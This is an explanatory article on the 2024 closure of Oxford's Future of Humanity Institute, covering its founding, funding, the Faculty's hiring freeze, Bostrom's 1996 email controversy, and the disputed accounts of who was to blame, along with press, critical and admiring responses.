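# The closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024

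## What the institute was, and the record of events from 2005 to its closure

On 16 April 2024 the University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the disasters that might cut them short. FHI had lasted nineteen years. The Faculty of Philosophy, which administered FHI, had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

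### A three-year project

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, had also studied physics and computational neuroscience. He was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty when he learned that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, planned to fund future-minded research at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for a few people for three years. According to FHI lore, the two men sat side by side at a donors' dinner. The journalist Tom Ough repeats the story in his November 2024 magazine article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, but warns that the details are no longer clear.

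The Future of Humanity Institute (2024) said in its closing statement that it aimed to study "big-picture questions for human civilization" while shielding researchers from ordinary academic pressures. Its researchers did not have to teach. The early work was mostly about the ethics of human enhancement (making people cleverer or longer-lived), and the European Union funded a project on it.

FHI became better known for its work on existential risk. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) uses the term for premature extinction or the loss of humanity's long-term potential, so a collapse that people survive but never recover from would also count. Some of the research tried to quantify such risks. Three FHI-linked researchers used the fossil record to estimate an upper bound on how often natural hazards wipe out a species like ours,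 and argued from it that human-made risks are larger.

Artificial intelligence became a major focus of FHI almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew so long that he published it as a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. By then FHI had hired its first technical AI safety researchers. It later added teams on AI governance and biological threats and, towards the end, a programme on whether digital minds might matter morally.

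Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, grew up partly in the same offices. Toby Ord, one of Bostrom's early hires, helped found it. The movement first focused on poverty in the developing world, but many of its members later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Part of the case for longtermism goes back to "Astronomical Waste", a paper Bostrom wrote in 2003, before FHI existed. If humans could one day settle other star systems, the future lives at stake vastly outnumber the people alive now. Bostrom cites a speculative estimate that at least 10<sup>46</sup> potential lives are lost for every century of delay (quoted in Ough 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*). Anyone who accepts numbers that large will think it enormously important whether humanity ever reaches that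 future. The argument affected FHI's budget as well as its research, since a foundation close to the movement became its largest donor.

### Inside the Faculty of Philosophy

By the later years, most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers. They seem to have ended up in a philosophy faculty because the institute started there. Bostrom's post was in the faculty, and FHI grew up, in Sandberg's words, "inside and alongside" the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a group of moral philosophers with whom it shared an office block called Littlegate House. The ethics of human enhancement fitted well in a philosophy faculty. By the time FHI took up machine learning and pandemic forecasting, which fitted less well, the arrangement was more than a decade old.

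In practice the Faculty ran FHI's appointments and released its grant money. When Sandberg applied for a job in 2005, Faculty staff interviewed him; he explained some neuroscience, mentioned he could build websites, and got the post. According to his Final Report, appointment panels included academics from outside FHI, so some early hiring favoured people whose work other academics would recognise. It was nearly impossible to hire a senior researcher whose discipline belonged to another faculty, and salaries had to fit Oxford's pay scales.

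Sandberg reports that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account within the Faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI's administrators called this amount of work "the Oxford" and used it as a unit. This is only one grant, and the count comes from a frustrated party, so it is weak evidence about the typical case. It does show that FHI depended on the Faculty for access to approved funds.

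FHI chose to employ people on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that it wanted to take chances on unproven people, and that firing anyone at Oxford is basically impossible. Perhaps 30% of those hired got an offer to stay on. FHI therefore had to keep recruiting just to stay the same size, and if recruiting stopped, it would shrink without anyone being dismissed.

### Money and headcount

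For its first few years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director. By Sandberg's figures, 60% of its funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, the interdisciplinary body that Martin's gift had created, 20% from private donors, and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted to know whether insurers who all rely on the same catastrophe models might all go wrong at once. The sums he lists total a little over £4 million for the period. The amounts grew after *Superintelligence* was published. FHI researchers won $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, and the European Research Council awarded a grant of €2 million.

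In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £1,620,452 to FHI. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's write-up of the grant, *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), puts FHI's income and spending at about £1 million a year and its unrestricted reserves at about £327,000. A million pounds of the new money was for reserves, so that FHI could offer someone a job without first waiting to hear about an academic grant. The foundation also had reservations, because it thought that junior researchers worked without much supervision and that a substantial share of FHI's most important work was Bostrom's own.

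In *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute*, the University of Oxford announced the second big grant, a donation of "up to £13.3 million", and called it the largest in the Faculty's history. The Oxford Martin School (2018) carried the same announcement on 10 October 2018. The donation was worth about three times everything Sandberg lists for the institute's first decade.

Oxford described £6 million of that maximum as an up-front commitment and the rest as contingent on hiring. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018, last revised January 2021), gives a slightly higher maximum of £13,428,434 over three years. The foundation had committed $12,250,810 of this, with the remainder "conditional on successful hiring". At the exchange rates of those years, the committed part was worth roughly £9 million to £10 million, so FHI could receive the remaining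 £3.5 million to £4.5 million or so only by hiring more people.

Sandberg writes that a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent because the Faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then froze it. FHI probably never received some of this money, since the conditional part of the grant depended on hiring and the freeze therefore stopped that income. After the closure, some readers concluded from Sandberg's account that FHI must have had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020, but the grant terms make that doubtful. For this grant alone to have left such a balance, Open Philanthropy would have had to pay out everything it had committed, and FHI would have had to spend almost none of it over two years when its staff was the largest it ever had. The actual balance is unknown and could still have been several million pounds.

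FHI used the new money to launch a Research Scholars Programme in 2018, which gave young researchers two years at the institute, and a doctoral scholarship scheme. Its AI governance team, later GovAI, became its largest before leaving the university in 2021. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Sandberg labels a floor plan from October 2019 "the point of maximal density".

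### The freeze

From this point, the record depends heavily on FHI's side. FHI's closing statement and Sandberg's Final Report describe the end in nearly identical sentences, so they amount to one account. Ough drew on the Final Report and interviewed Bostrom and several former staff, but got no interview with the Faculty's chair. Ough's book chapter expands the magazine article, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

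In its closing statement, FHI says the Faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020, attributes it to the university, and says it came as a shock. "Shock" may be slightly too strong, since one FHI veteran told Ough that when staff listed things that might kill the institute in a 2019 exercise, many suggested some kind of administrative trouble and some named a hiring freeze. Oxford didn't mention the freeze in either of its public statements about the closure.

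The restriction on FHI's hiring was separate from Oxford's pandemic recruitment freeze, although the dates overlap. The University of Oxford (2020) restricted recruitment in all departments from 21 April 2020, for an initial twelve months, but exempted posts in grades 1 to 10 that external grants paid for in full. Philanthropists were paying for much of FHI by then, so the exemption probably covered many of its jobs. The general freeze cannot easily explain why FHI in particular could not hire, still less why the restriction lasted for years.

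The freeze was not total, and Ough reports that it was occasionally eased "on a negotiated basis". The grant records are harder to interpret. In May 2020 Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling £1,298,023 to support the hiring of future research scholars. In 2021, with the freeze supposedly in force, it recommended another $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's early-career programmes, to be paid through the university. This may have been one of the negotiated exceptions, or FHI may have been unable to use the money, since a recommendation shows only that the donor was willing to give it.

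Some funding bypassed the university. Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 for FHI's administration and operations through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects. *Effective Ventures Foundation* (Good Ventures, 2022) records that the same charity received a recommended £1.5 million in December 2022 for the offices that FHI shared with other longtermist groups. Open Philanthropy, which wanted to keep funding FHI, lists eight grants to the institute itself, worth about $20.4 million in total.

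In 2021 FHI moved to shared offices in Trajan House, on the outskirts of the city, where its neighbours included the Centre for Effective Altruism. On Ough's account, the move made intellectual sense but may not have helped relations with Oxford. It also had odd results, such as a nap room that university employees were not allowed to use. Senior staff came in less often than before. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in a letter critical of Bostrom's management. Sandberg notes that FHI lost the ability to update its own website in 2022.

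Ough writes that headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level by June 2022, but gives no figure for either year. The operations manager, Tanya Singh, who had arrived in 2017, left that June, and the Faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator on secondment who covered a fraction of her hours.

For a few months that summer, a new source of money seemed likely. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, was planning very large-scale longtermist philanthropy, and FHI staff were among those who travelled between Oxford and his base in the Bahamas. FTX collapsed in November 2022, though Ough gives the date as October. Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged the reputation of effective altruism and, in Ough's view, FHI's as well.

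### The 1996 email

On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted on Twitter a document by Bostrom titled "Apology for an Old Email". Bostrom had sent the email in 1996, aged 23, to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about radical life extension and similar technologies. In a thread about offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that he liked blunt and repugnant formulations so long as they were correct, and gave as an example a sentence asserting that black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he thought the sentence was true. He added that this did not mean he disliked black people or thought it right to treat them badly, and used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear the sentence. By his own account, he apologised on the list within 24 hours.

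Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, found the email. Bostrom heard that Torres was about to publish it and published it himself first, with an apology. "I completely repudiate this disgusting email," he wrote. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including disparities in cognitive capacity. He said that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his area of expertise. Some FHI staff and people outside the institute disapproved of the apology, and one alumnus described it to Ough as "insensitive".

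The university suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated. What follows is based on Ough's interviews. During the suspension, Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do any FHI business. When staff asked the university about the institute's future, it declined to discuss it with them, saying such matters were for the director. For about seven months, therefore, the only person with standing to negotiate for FHI was forbidden to do so.

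The investigation ended in Bostrom's favour. According to Ough, a university representative told him in August 2023 that the university did not consider him a racist or believe he held racist opinions, and that it accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom returned to his duties.

### Rescue plans and closure

Senior staff had been looking for a way out for some time. Ough describes four plans but dates none of them:

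- Bostrom would go on directing the research, and a chief executive would take over the management.
- FHI would move into one of Oxford's colleges, which are largely self-governing.
- It would leave the university and become an independent organisation.
- It would transfer to the Faculty of Physics.

None of the four plans went ahead. The transfer to Physics got no further than discussions with that faculty. Leaving Oxford was the plan most clearly within FHI's power, but staff were reluctant because they valued the university's name.

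In late 2023, according to FHI's closing statement and the Final Report, the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Because the institute was staffed on short contracts and could not recruit, this decision more or less amounted to closing it. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that he learned of the closure only in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him at his desk that FHI was closing down and that he would have to give his computer back.

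FHI closed on 16 April, the date given in both its closing statement and The Oxford Times. Bostrom was in an Alpine chalet, working on a book. Ord gathered the remaining staff and some friends at a pub for what they called a wake, and afterwards posted the closing statement on the website.

Oxford commented on the closure in two short statements. A university spokesperson told The Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after such consideration. Oxford told Daily Nous, a blog for academic philosophers, that it had "taken the difficult decision" to close the institute, and thanked the research team. In both statements, it praised FHI's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue work in the field. It did not give a specific reason for the closure or mention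 the freeze, the contracts or the email. When Ough later sent a detailed list of questions, the university repeated the statement about structures.

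## What the people involved say caused the closure

Almost everything known about why FHI closed comes from people who worked there. Chris Timpson, who became the Faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment when Ough asked for an interview, and none of the main accounts quotes anyone from the Faculty explaining the freeze. But the former staff disagree with one another, and several put much of the blame on FHI, which makes their testimony more useful than if they all told the same story.

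### The Final Report

Sandberg wrote the Final Report with input from colleagues and called it an oral history "from some of its members". He warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete, and that others at FHI would have emphasized different things. He had worked at the institute since 2006 and was about to lose his post. Oxford's research archive gives the report a deposit date of 12 April 2024, four days before the closure. The archive lists it under the Philosophy Faculty because Sandberg worked there, which doesn't mean that the Faculty agreed with him.

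Sandberg mainly blames the "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" in FHI's last years. FHI was used to moving quickly, and the Faculty had rigid rules and made decisions slowly. He complains that FHI could not hire anyone without a conventional academic background, and that this practically blocked it from taking on some people from under-represented groups. He also says that GovAI left the university to escape the Faculty's restrictions. He never says what reason, if any, the Faculty gave for the freeze.

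The same report has a short section on FHI's own mistakes, headed "Where we failed". Sandberg writes that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics, or into getting to know people, to keep a stable relationship with the Faculty. Several times it made "serious missteps" in messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would react. It also kept the informal habits of a small group after it had grown large, a problem he thinks "we somewhat failed" to solve. These admissions are probably more reliable than the complaints, since he had little to gain by making them. But they are vague. He gives no example of a misjudged message and doesn't say who received one.

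Sandberg was blunter in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a blog post he wrote on the day he handed in his laptop. He says FHI closed because it did not fit the administrative culture around it. He compares Oxford to a coral reef, built haphazardly over centuries and full of holes where colourful fish can hide. FHI was a fish that "grew too big for its hole". It could either stay exposed to predators or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours. On this account, the trouble could start without anyone disliking FHI, if FHI grew and its relationships did not keep up.

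Bostrom once saw advantages in Oxford's inefficiency. In a 2018 poem reprinted in the Final Report, he wrote that Oxford has a "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules", but that its inefficiency also leaves hiding places where odd things can grow. FHI got its £13.3 million grant that same year, after which it was much too large to go unnoticed.

### Emails, a lost grant and a SIM card

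The 308 emails behind the joke unit "the Oxford" were those of Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale and first came to FHI as a volunteer doing office chores. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread on Sandberg's report, he wrote under his own name that the number was no exaggeration. His account of the emails is first-hand, though it comes from one side. He concluded that "FHI died because Oxford killed it."

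A more serious case dates from the first months of the pandemic, when FHI researchers set up a Covid forecasting project. According to Sandberg, it supplied analysis to officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, wanted to expand it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but Ough writes that the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it was meant to pay for outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

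Some FHI staff thought that delays like this cost lives. That is hard to establish from one cancelled project, since nobody knows whether governments would have acted on the forecasts. Kulveit made a milder complaint, telling Ough that there was "some mismatch" between the speed of a crisis and the speed at which academia processes grants. If he is right, many other university departments would have had the same problem, so the case is little evidence of how the Faculty felt about FHI in particular.

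The Faculty had its own grievances, though we know of them only second-hand. Staff got into trouble for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. Ough was told that FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly bill. These lapses are too minor to explain a three-year hiring freeze, but each made work for the Faculty office, and a university has ordinary reasons for wanting work email on its own systems and for checking where its employees are going.

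Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was highly cited, peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". This difference was not much of a problem at first, when money was short and staff felt they had to produce work other academics would recognise. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers in FHI's first twenty months or so. Large donations with few conditions later freed staff from that pressure and let FHI pursue its own agenda, but probably also gave it less reason to do the kind of work the Faculty admired.

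### Who was to blame

Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the university designed its restrictions to throttle FHI. Their agreement is good evidence of how bad relations had become, but it is weak evidence of the university's motive because none of them made the decisions. Staff also suspected the Faculty of sabotaging the proposed move to Physics. One alumnus wondered whether jealousy played a part, and a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism spoke of personal grudges. Ough offers no evidence that any of these suspicions is true.

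Bostrom attributes the closure partly to a difference in culture. He says the Faculty thought of hiring as replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another forty years later, whereas FHI wanted to recruit for whatever question looked most important at the time. But he also seems to think some of the obstruction was deliberate. He told Ough that he regrets not closing FHI himself in 2019 or 2020, as new rules and procedures were arriving "to throw sand into the gears". The closure was a relief to him.

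Several staff say that relations worsened when Timpson became chair in 2018. They may be right, but that same year FHI received its largest grant, started new programmes for young researchers, and began to send far more work through the Faculty's offices. Another chair might well have resisted too, so the staff's recollections aren't enough to establish how much of the decline was due to Timpson rather than to FHI's growth.

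FHI also tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to argue to the university's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that Oxford did not welcome this, which is plausible, since it amounted to having a donor lobby the head of the university about how a faculty managed its own staff. It may be one of the missteps Sandberg had in mind. Ough does not date the request, so it is unclear whether it came before the freeze or was a response to it.

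Bostrom was not well placed to repair the institute's relations with the Faculty. By all accounts, Ough writes, he spent little time on them. He arrived at the office in the afternoon, worked into the small hours, and spent half of each year with his family in Montreal. Tanya Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, estimated that she knocked on his door seven or eight times in five years. This routine suited his work on books, but it left his staff to deal with the Faculty.

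Owen Cotton-Barratt said the same in his resignation letter of August 2021, which he showed to Ough. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who was disinclined to put effort into communicating with staff. He thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute. The letter is unusually good evidence because Cotton-Barratt wrote it to Bostrom more than two years before the decision on contracts, when he still hoped it would help FHI improve.

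Cotton-Barratt had shared the letter with FHI staff and a few allies. It then reached the Faculty, though not through him, so the Faculty could see that a senior member of FHI agreed that the director had neglected the relationship. Bostrom considered the letter well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar and now a critic of FHI, told Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and overrode signs that something was wrong. She said stubbornness might be good in a philosopher, but not in the head of an institute who has to navigate difficult politics.

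### Ó hÉigeartaigh and Habryka

The harshest judgement of Bostrom's management came from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the Final Report calls "our very capable administrator". He joined FHI in 2011, spent four years dealing with the Faculty, and became the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. On 20 April 2024, in the forum thread on Sandberg's report, he answered someone who had asked whether the cause was jealousy, concern for reputation or "garden variety incompetence". He picked the last, and meant Bostrom's. He expected that Bostrom's handling of the relationship was "the single biggest" contributor to the outcome. (He posted as Sean_o_h, but Ough quotes his comments under his full name.)

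Ó hÉigeartaigh supported this with a story from 2011. When he arrived, FHI staff regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh went to see him and discovered that FHI had been skipping procedures and causing him a lot of extra work. The two began meeting monthly, and nearly everything FHI wanted turned out to be possible. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

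Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Bostrom fought over too many small things, including fonts and expensive cups, and used up goodwill that FHI needed for larger ones. He also disliked that FHI praised administrators for working punishing hours instead of fixing what made those hours necessary. Flynn, who blamed Oxford for the closure, had similar misgivings about the hours and wrote that the work had terrible consequences for some colleagues' health, family lives and careers.

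Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected. He thought Bostrom had surely made mistakes, but that an institute under such pressure has to choose between pleasing its host and keeping its independence, and that Bostrom was right to choose independence. He argued that similar institutes that were more accommodating had gone on to produce worse work, and named two at Cambridge, including the one Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to set up. He was rude about both and offered little evidence for the comparison in the thread.

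The two men were partly answering different questions. Habryka mostly argued that Bostrom's choices were worth their downsides, which could be true even if FHI's refusal to accommodate the university led to the closure. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that intellectual independence, following the university's procedures and maintaining a good relationship with it are separate things, and that FHI could have kept its independence while being much more accommodating about the other two.

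The known complaints mostly support his view. Filling in a risk assessment or cancelling a SIM card would not have changed FHI's research. Habryka's argument is stronger on hiring, because those Faculty rules did affect what FHI could study. A team that cannot recruit computer scientists or people with unusual careers will end up working on different problems.

Both men softened their positions somewhat by the end. After talking privately to other people who had been at FHI, Habryka said he had more sympathy for the view that a lack of empathy and practicality towards the university had done a lot of damage. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that Oxford had behaved very badly at points. He compared the last years to a failing marriage in which each side saw everything the other did in the worst light, and thought relations might by then have been too bad for monthly meetings to help. He stood by his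 claim about Bostrom but said he would normally have put it less bluntly. His direct experience is limited, since his four years at FHI ended well before the freeze, although he was still trying to help find a solution with Oxford in 2022.

### Checking the explanations against the dates

The closure involved two decisions, the freeze in 2020 and the refusal to renew contracts in late 2023. Some of the suggested causes came after the freeze, so they cannot explain it.

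| Suggested cause | Date | Could it explain the freeze? | Could it explain the 2023 decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction over procedures | By 2011 | Yes | Yes |
| New Faculty chair | 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| FHI's rapid growth | Mainly 2017 to 2019 | Yes | Only indirectly, as FHI had since shrunk |
| Cotton-Barratt's letter | August 2021 | No | Possibly |
| Collapse of FTX | November 2022 | No | Possibly |
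| Bostrom's 1996 email becomes public | January 2023 | No | Possibly |

The two scandals, which are the best-known events of FHI's last years, cannot have caused the freeze. They did not start the decline either, because FHI had already shrunk to its 2017 size by June 2022, five months before FTX collapsed. Three-year contracts that began just before the freeze would have ended in 2023 anyway. At the wake, Ord called FHI's closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. If so, the freeze might have closed FHI even without the scandals.

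The scandals could still have affected the final decision. Bostrom told Ough that he asked the university whether the email had anything to do with it, and that the university said no. Oxford has not contradicted him. But one would expect the university to deny it either way, since it had cleared him only a few months earlier and could hardly justify closing his institute over the same email. The email may also have contributed to the closure indirectly, through Bostrom's suspension.

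Bostrom says Oxford told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This is fairly plausible, since Sandberg himself says the Faculty was short of administrative capacity even before the freeze, and staff had to process all of FHI's short contracts.

It is less convincing as an explanation for 2023. FHI was much smaller by then, and a willing donor could presumably have paid for more administrators, although the Faculty would still have had to hire and supervise them. Ough adds that Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, with entirely different staff, within four months of the closure. This suggests that the Faculty had room for some projects of this kind, though a new lab might need far less administration than FHI did.

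### The other institute in the Faculty

The Faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded in 2018 to study how people can do the most good. Its researchers wrote about existential risk, AI and the long-term future, much as FHI's did. William MacAskill, who founded the effective altruism movement with Ord, worked there. Sandberg notes that GPI also had offices in Trajan House. Nobody on FHI's side mentions a similar freeze at GPI, which suggests that the Faculty wasn't simply objecting to longtermism or to sharing a building with effective altruists.

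GPI was more conventional. Its staff published in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and alumni of its economics training programme went on to places such as MIT, Stanford and Chicago. Ough calls it "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". The contrast supports Bowerman's point about what the Faculty valued, but it is only one comparison, and GPI also had different leaders and began without the quarrels FHI had accumulated over thirteen years.

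In his 2025 book, Ough still described the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as having survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, but it closed at the end of July that year, a little over fifteen months after FHI. GPI gives no reason for the closure on its website and doesn't say who made the decision. If the Faculty pushed it out, then publishing in the right journals kept GPI open only a little longer than FHI. If its money ran out or its leaders chose to stop, the closure isn't evidence about the Faculty, and GPI remains a fair example of a longtermist institute that the Faculty tolerated during the years of FHI's freeze.

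## How the press, critics and admirers read the closure

Journalists who covered the closure in April 2024 had few sources beyond FHI's closing statement and the Final Report. Most articles repeated FHI's account, and those that added to it mostly added details of scandals.

### The news coverage

The technology site 404 Media built its story, *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, around two long quotations from FHI's closing statement, one about the freeze and the contracts and the other about the ideas FHI had helped to start. The story adds little more than the founding and a few donors. The Oxford Times combined the statement with Sandberg's line about suffocation by bureaucracy. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* also follows Sandberg on the causes. All three outlets were relaying FHI's account, so their agreement about "administrative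 headwinds" is not extra evidence for it.

The Guardian ran Nick Robins-Early's story on 19 April under the headline "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher". In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) complains that the newspaper played up a single donation. He has a point, since Musk gave £1 million in 2015, according to the student paper Cherwell, whereas Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was worth up to £13.3 million, as Robins-Early himself reported.

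Robins-Early also wrote that critics of longtermism say it applies an extreme calculus that disregards present problems such as poverty and climate change, and that it veers into authoritarian ideas. His example of such ideas was a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear so that AI could watch for dangerous behaviour. Bostrom described this device in a 2019 paper on whether some future invention might let a single person devastate civilisation. He used it to illustrate how much surveillance it might take to prevent that, and did not recommend introducing it.

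The Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, followed with Andrew Anthony's "Eugenics on steroids" article. The phrase comes from Émile Torres, the critic who had found Bostrom's 1996 email, and it describes the work of FHI and its offshoots. On the reason for the closure, Torres told Anthony it was their understanding that the email "was the last straw for the Oxford philosophy department". Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, quoted the passage in a newsletter the same month.

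Torres's description of the email as the last straw is the only direct claim in the coverage that it led to the closure, and the evidence for it is weak. Torres was not part of the Faculty, and Bostrom says Oxford told him the opposite. Even if Torres is right, a last straw implies earlier causes, and those could have been larger.

Cherwell used Torres's phrase in its headline, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The headline is literally accurate, but a reader could easily take the accusation to be the reason for the closure. The student journalists took the freeze, the contracts and an admission of FHI's failings from FHI's own documents. They also mentioned the email, Bankman-Fried's fraud and his friendship with MacAskill, but gave no evidence that any of these influenced the Faculty. They wrote that controversies had occurred "throughout the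 Institute's lifetime", although both of their examples date from its last eighteen months.

Drezner, who had just finished teaching a course on the end of the world, wrote that FHI might have closed because people had "recognized the flaws in 'longtermism.'" His evidence was the Guardian's summary of the critics, which covers why some people dislike longtermism but not what anyone at Oxford thought of it. His better argument was that few interest groups care about existential risk, so a handful of very rich donors can have an outsized influence on how people think about it. He wanted other foundations to pay for rival ideas. The worry about donors is fair in FHI's case, because it came to depend heavily on Open Philanthropy.

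### The critics' case

Torres takes the 1996 email as a sign of a brutal utilitarian view of humanity, rather than a young man's bad phrasing. Torres also cites a passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks about "dysgenic pressures", meaning the spread of supposedly undesirable traits because the people who have them have more children. Bostrom wrote that intellectual achievement and fertility seemed to be negatively correlated in some places, and that in the long run humans might become "less brainy but more fertile". He added that IQ scores had actually been rising, and that genetic engineering would probably arrive before such a slow process mattered, though the prospect of genetic engineering will not reassure someone worried about eugenics.

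Torres's criticism is strongest for FHI's early years, when much of the research was about human enhancement. Whether that research counts as eugenics depends partly on whether the word requires coercion. Defenders of enhancement usually say they want to give parents a choice, and critics reply that such a choice still ranks people by intelligence.

The argument is weaker against longtermism as a whole. According to Ough, longtermism also owes a lot to the philosophers Derek Parfit and John Broome, and Ord came to it from work on global poverty. A person can think future lives matter as much as present ones without having any view on who should have children.

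The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of human genetic modification, made a similar criticism to Torres's. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* describes FHI's interests as "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". It says FHI's broad inquiry "evolved before long" into promoting effective altruism, longtermism and genetic enhancement. This order is partly wrong, since FHI took up enhancement first and had largely dropped it by the early 2010s.

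Carla Cremer's criticism is more useful for judging the research, because she had been a research scholar at FHI. She told Ough that FHI's research may have been influential, but that much of it was poor and some may have harmed efforts to understand and deal with global risk. She mainly objects to treating risks such as AI, pandemics and climate change separately. She would instead look at the overall level of risk in the system and at the actors, institutions and dynamics that raise it.

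Ough illustrates this with pandemics. People who work on existential risk often recommend better protective equipment, which helps once a disease is spreading. Further upstream, factory farms make outbreaks of animal diseases more frequent and more severe. Their owners collect the profits while everyone shares the danger, so the practice continues. On Cremer's view, a researcher who studies only the outbreak will miss the incentives that keep producing new ones. She compared this neglect to a brain overriding the body's signals of stress, and said Bostrom had run FHI in the same way. ("Autocratic" is Ough's word for his leadership.)

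Ough reports that FHI's side usually answers that looking upstream is valid but unlikely to produce immediate results, especially for a small institution. The point about size is reasonable, since forty researchers were not going to reform world agriculture. The point about immediate results is odd coming from FHI, which existed to do work that might not produce results for decades. Neither point answers Cremer's charge of low quality, though she gave Ough no examples of bad papers. FHI did do some research on systemic risk, notably for the reinsurer Amlin. But in his farewell post, which a reader copied into the forum thread on his Final Report, Sandberg conceded something close to Cremer's complaint, writing that FHI's shared model of the world may have needed "more constant challenge".

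In *Death in academia*, published in the communist paper Weekly Worker, Paul Demarty (2024) objects to the way longtermists use probabilities. They want to weigh, say, a one per cent chance of human extinction against certain suffering today. Demarty argues that the chance of nuclear war depends on political conditions, and that the present system of states might last, or give way to a few rival empires or to warlords. Putting a number on the danger over centuries would therefore require predicting social change itself. He concludes that these figures are no more than "numerology".

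In its closing statement, FHI claimed nearly the opposite, listing among its major contributions the demonstration that rigorous research on such questions was possible at all. Each side is right about some of the work. The estimate of natural extinction risk mentioned earlier rests on fossils and requires no political forecasting. Demarty's objection has much more force against estimates of the danger from future weapons or AI, which depend on what governments and companies will do. Even there, a government deciding how much to spend on prevention has to guess the odds, and a rough stated number is at least open to criticism.

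Demarty also objects on political grounds. As a Marxist, he favours long-term planning, but he thinks it has to be democratic because it requires continual decisions. He argues that longtermists have only billionaires to rely on, who can't depart far from what the market rewards.

Demarty was more careful than most of the press about the closure itself. He noticed that the freeze came before Bankman-Fried's downfall, and suspected instead that FHI did not suit Oxford's "fusty and sectarian" taste for technical analytic philosophy, but admitted that he did not know what had put the philosophers off. He was less careful about money, listing Bankman-Fried among FHI's generous donors without naming a sum, whereas Ough describes only philanthropy that Bankman-Fried was planning.

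### The admirers' case

Fin Moorhouse, who had worked at FHI as Ord's research assistant, posted the most popular comment in the forum thread a day after the closure. He called FHI "staggeringly influential; more than many realise" and listed fourteen ideas for which he thought it could claim significant credit. He also credited it with incubating research on AI governance, biological risk and, more tentatively, digital minds, and said its staff had coined much of the terminology.

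One of his examples is the information hazard, Bostrom's term for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The recipe for a deadly virus is an obvious case. The idea is awkward for academics, who normally assume they should publish what they find.

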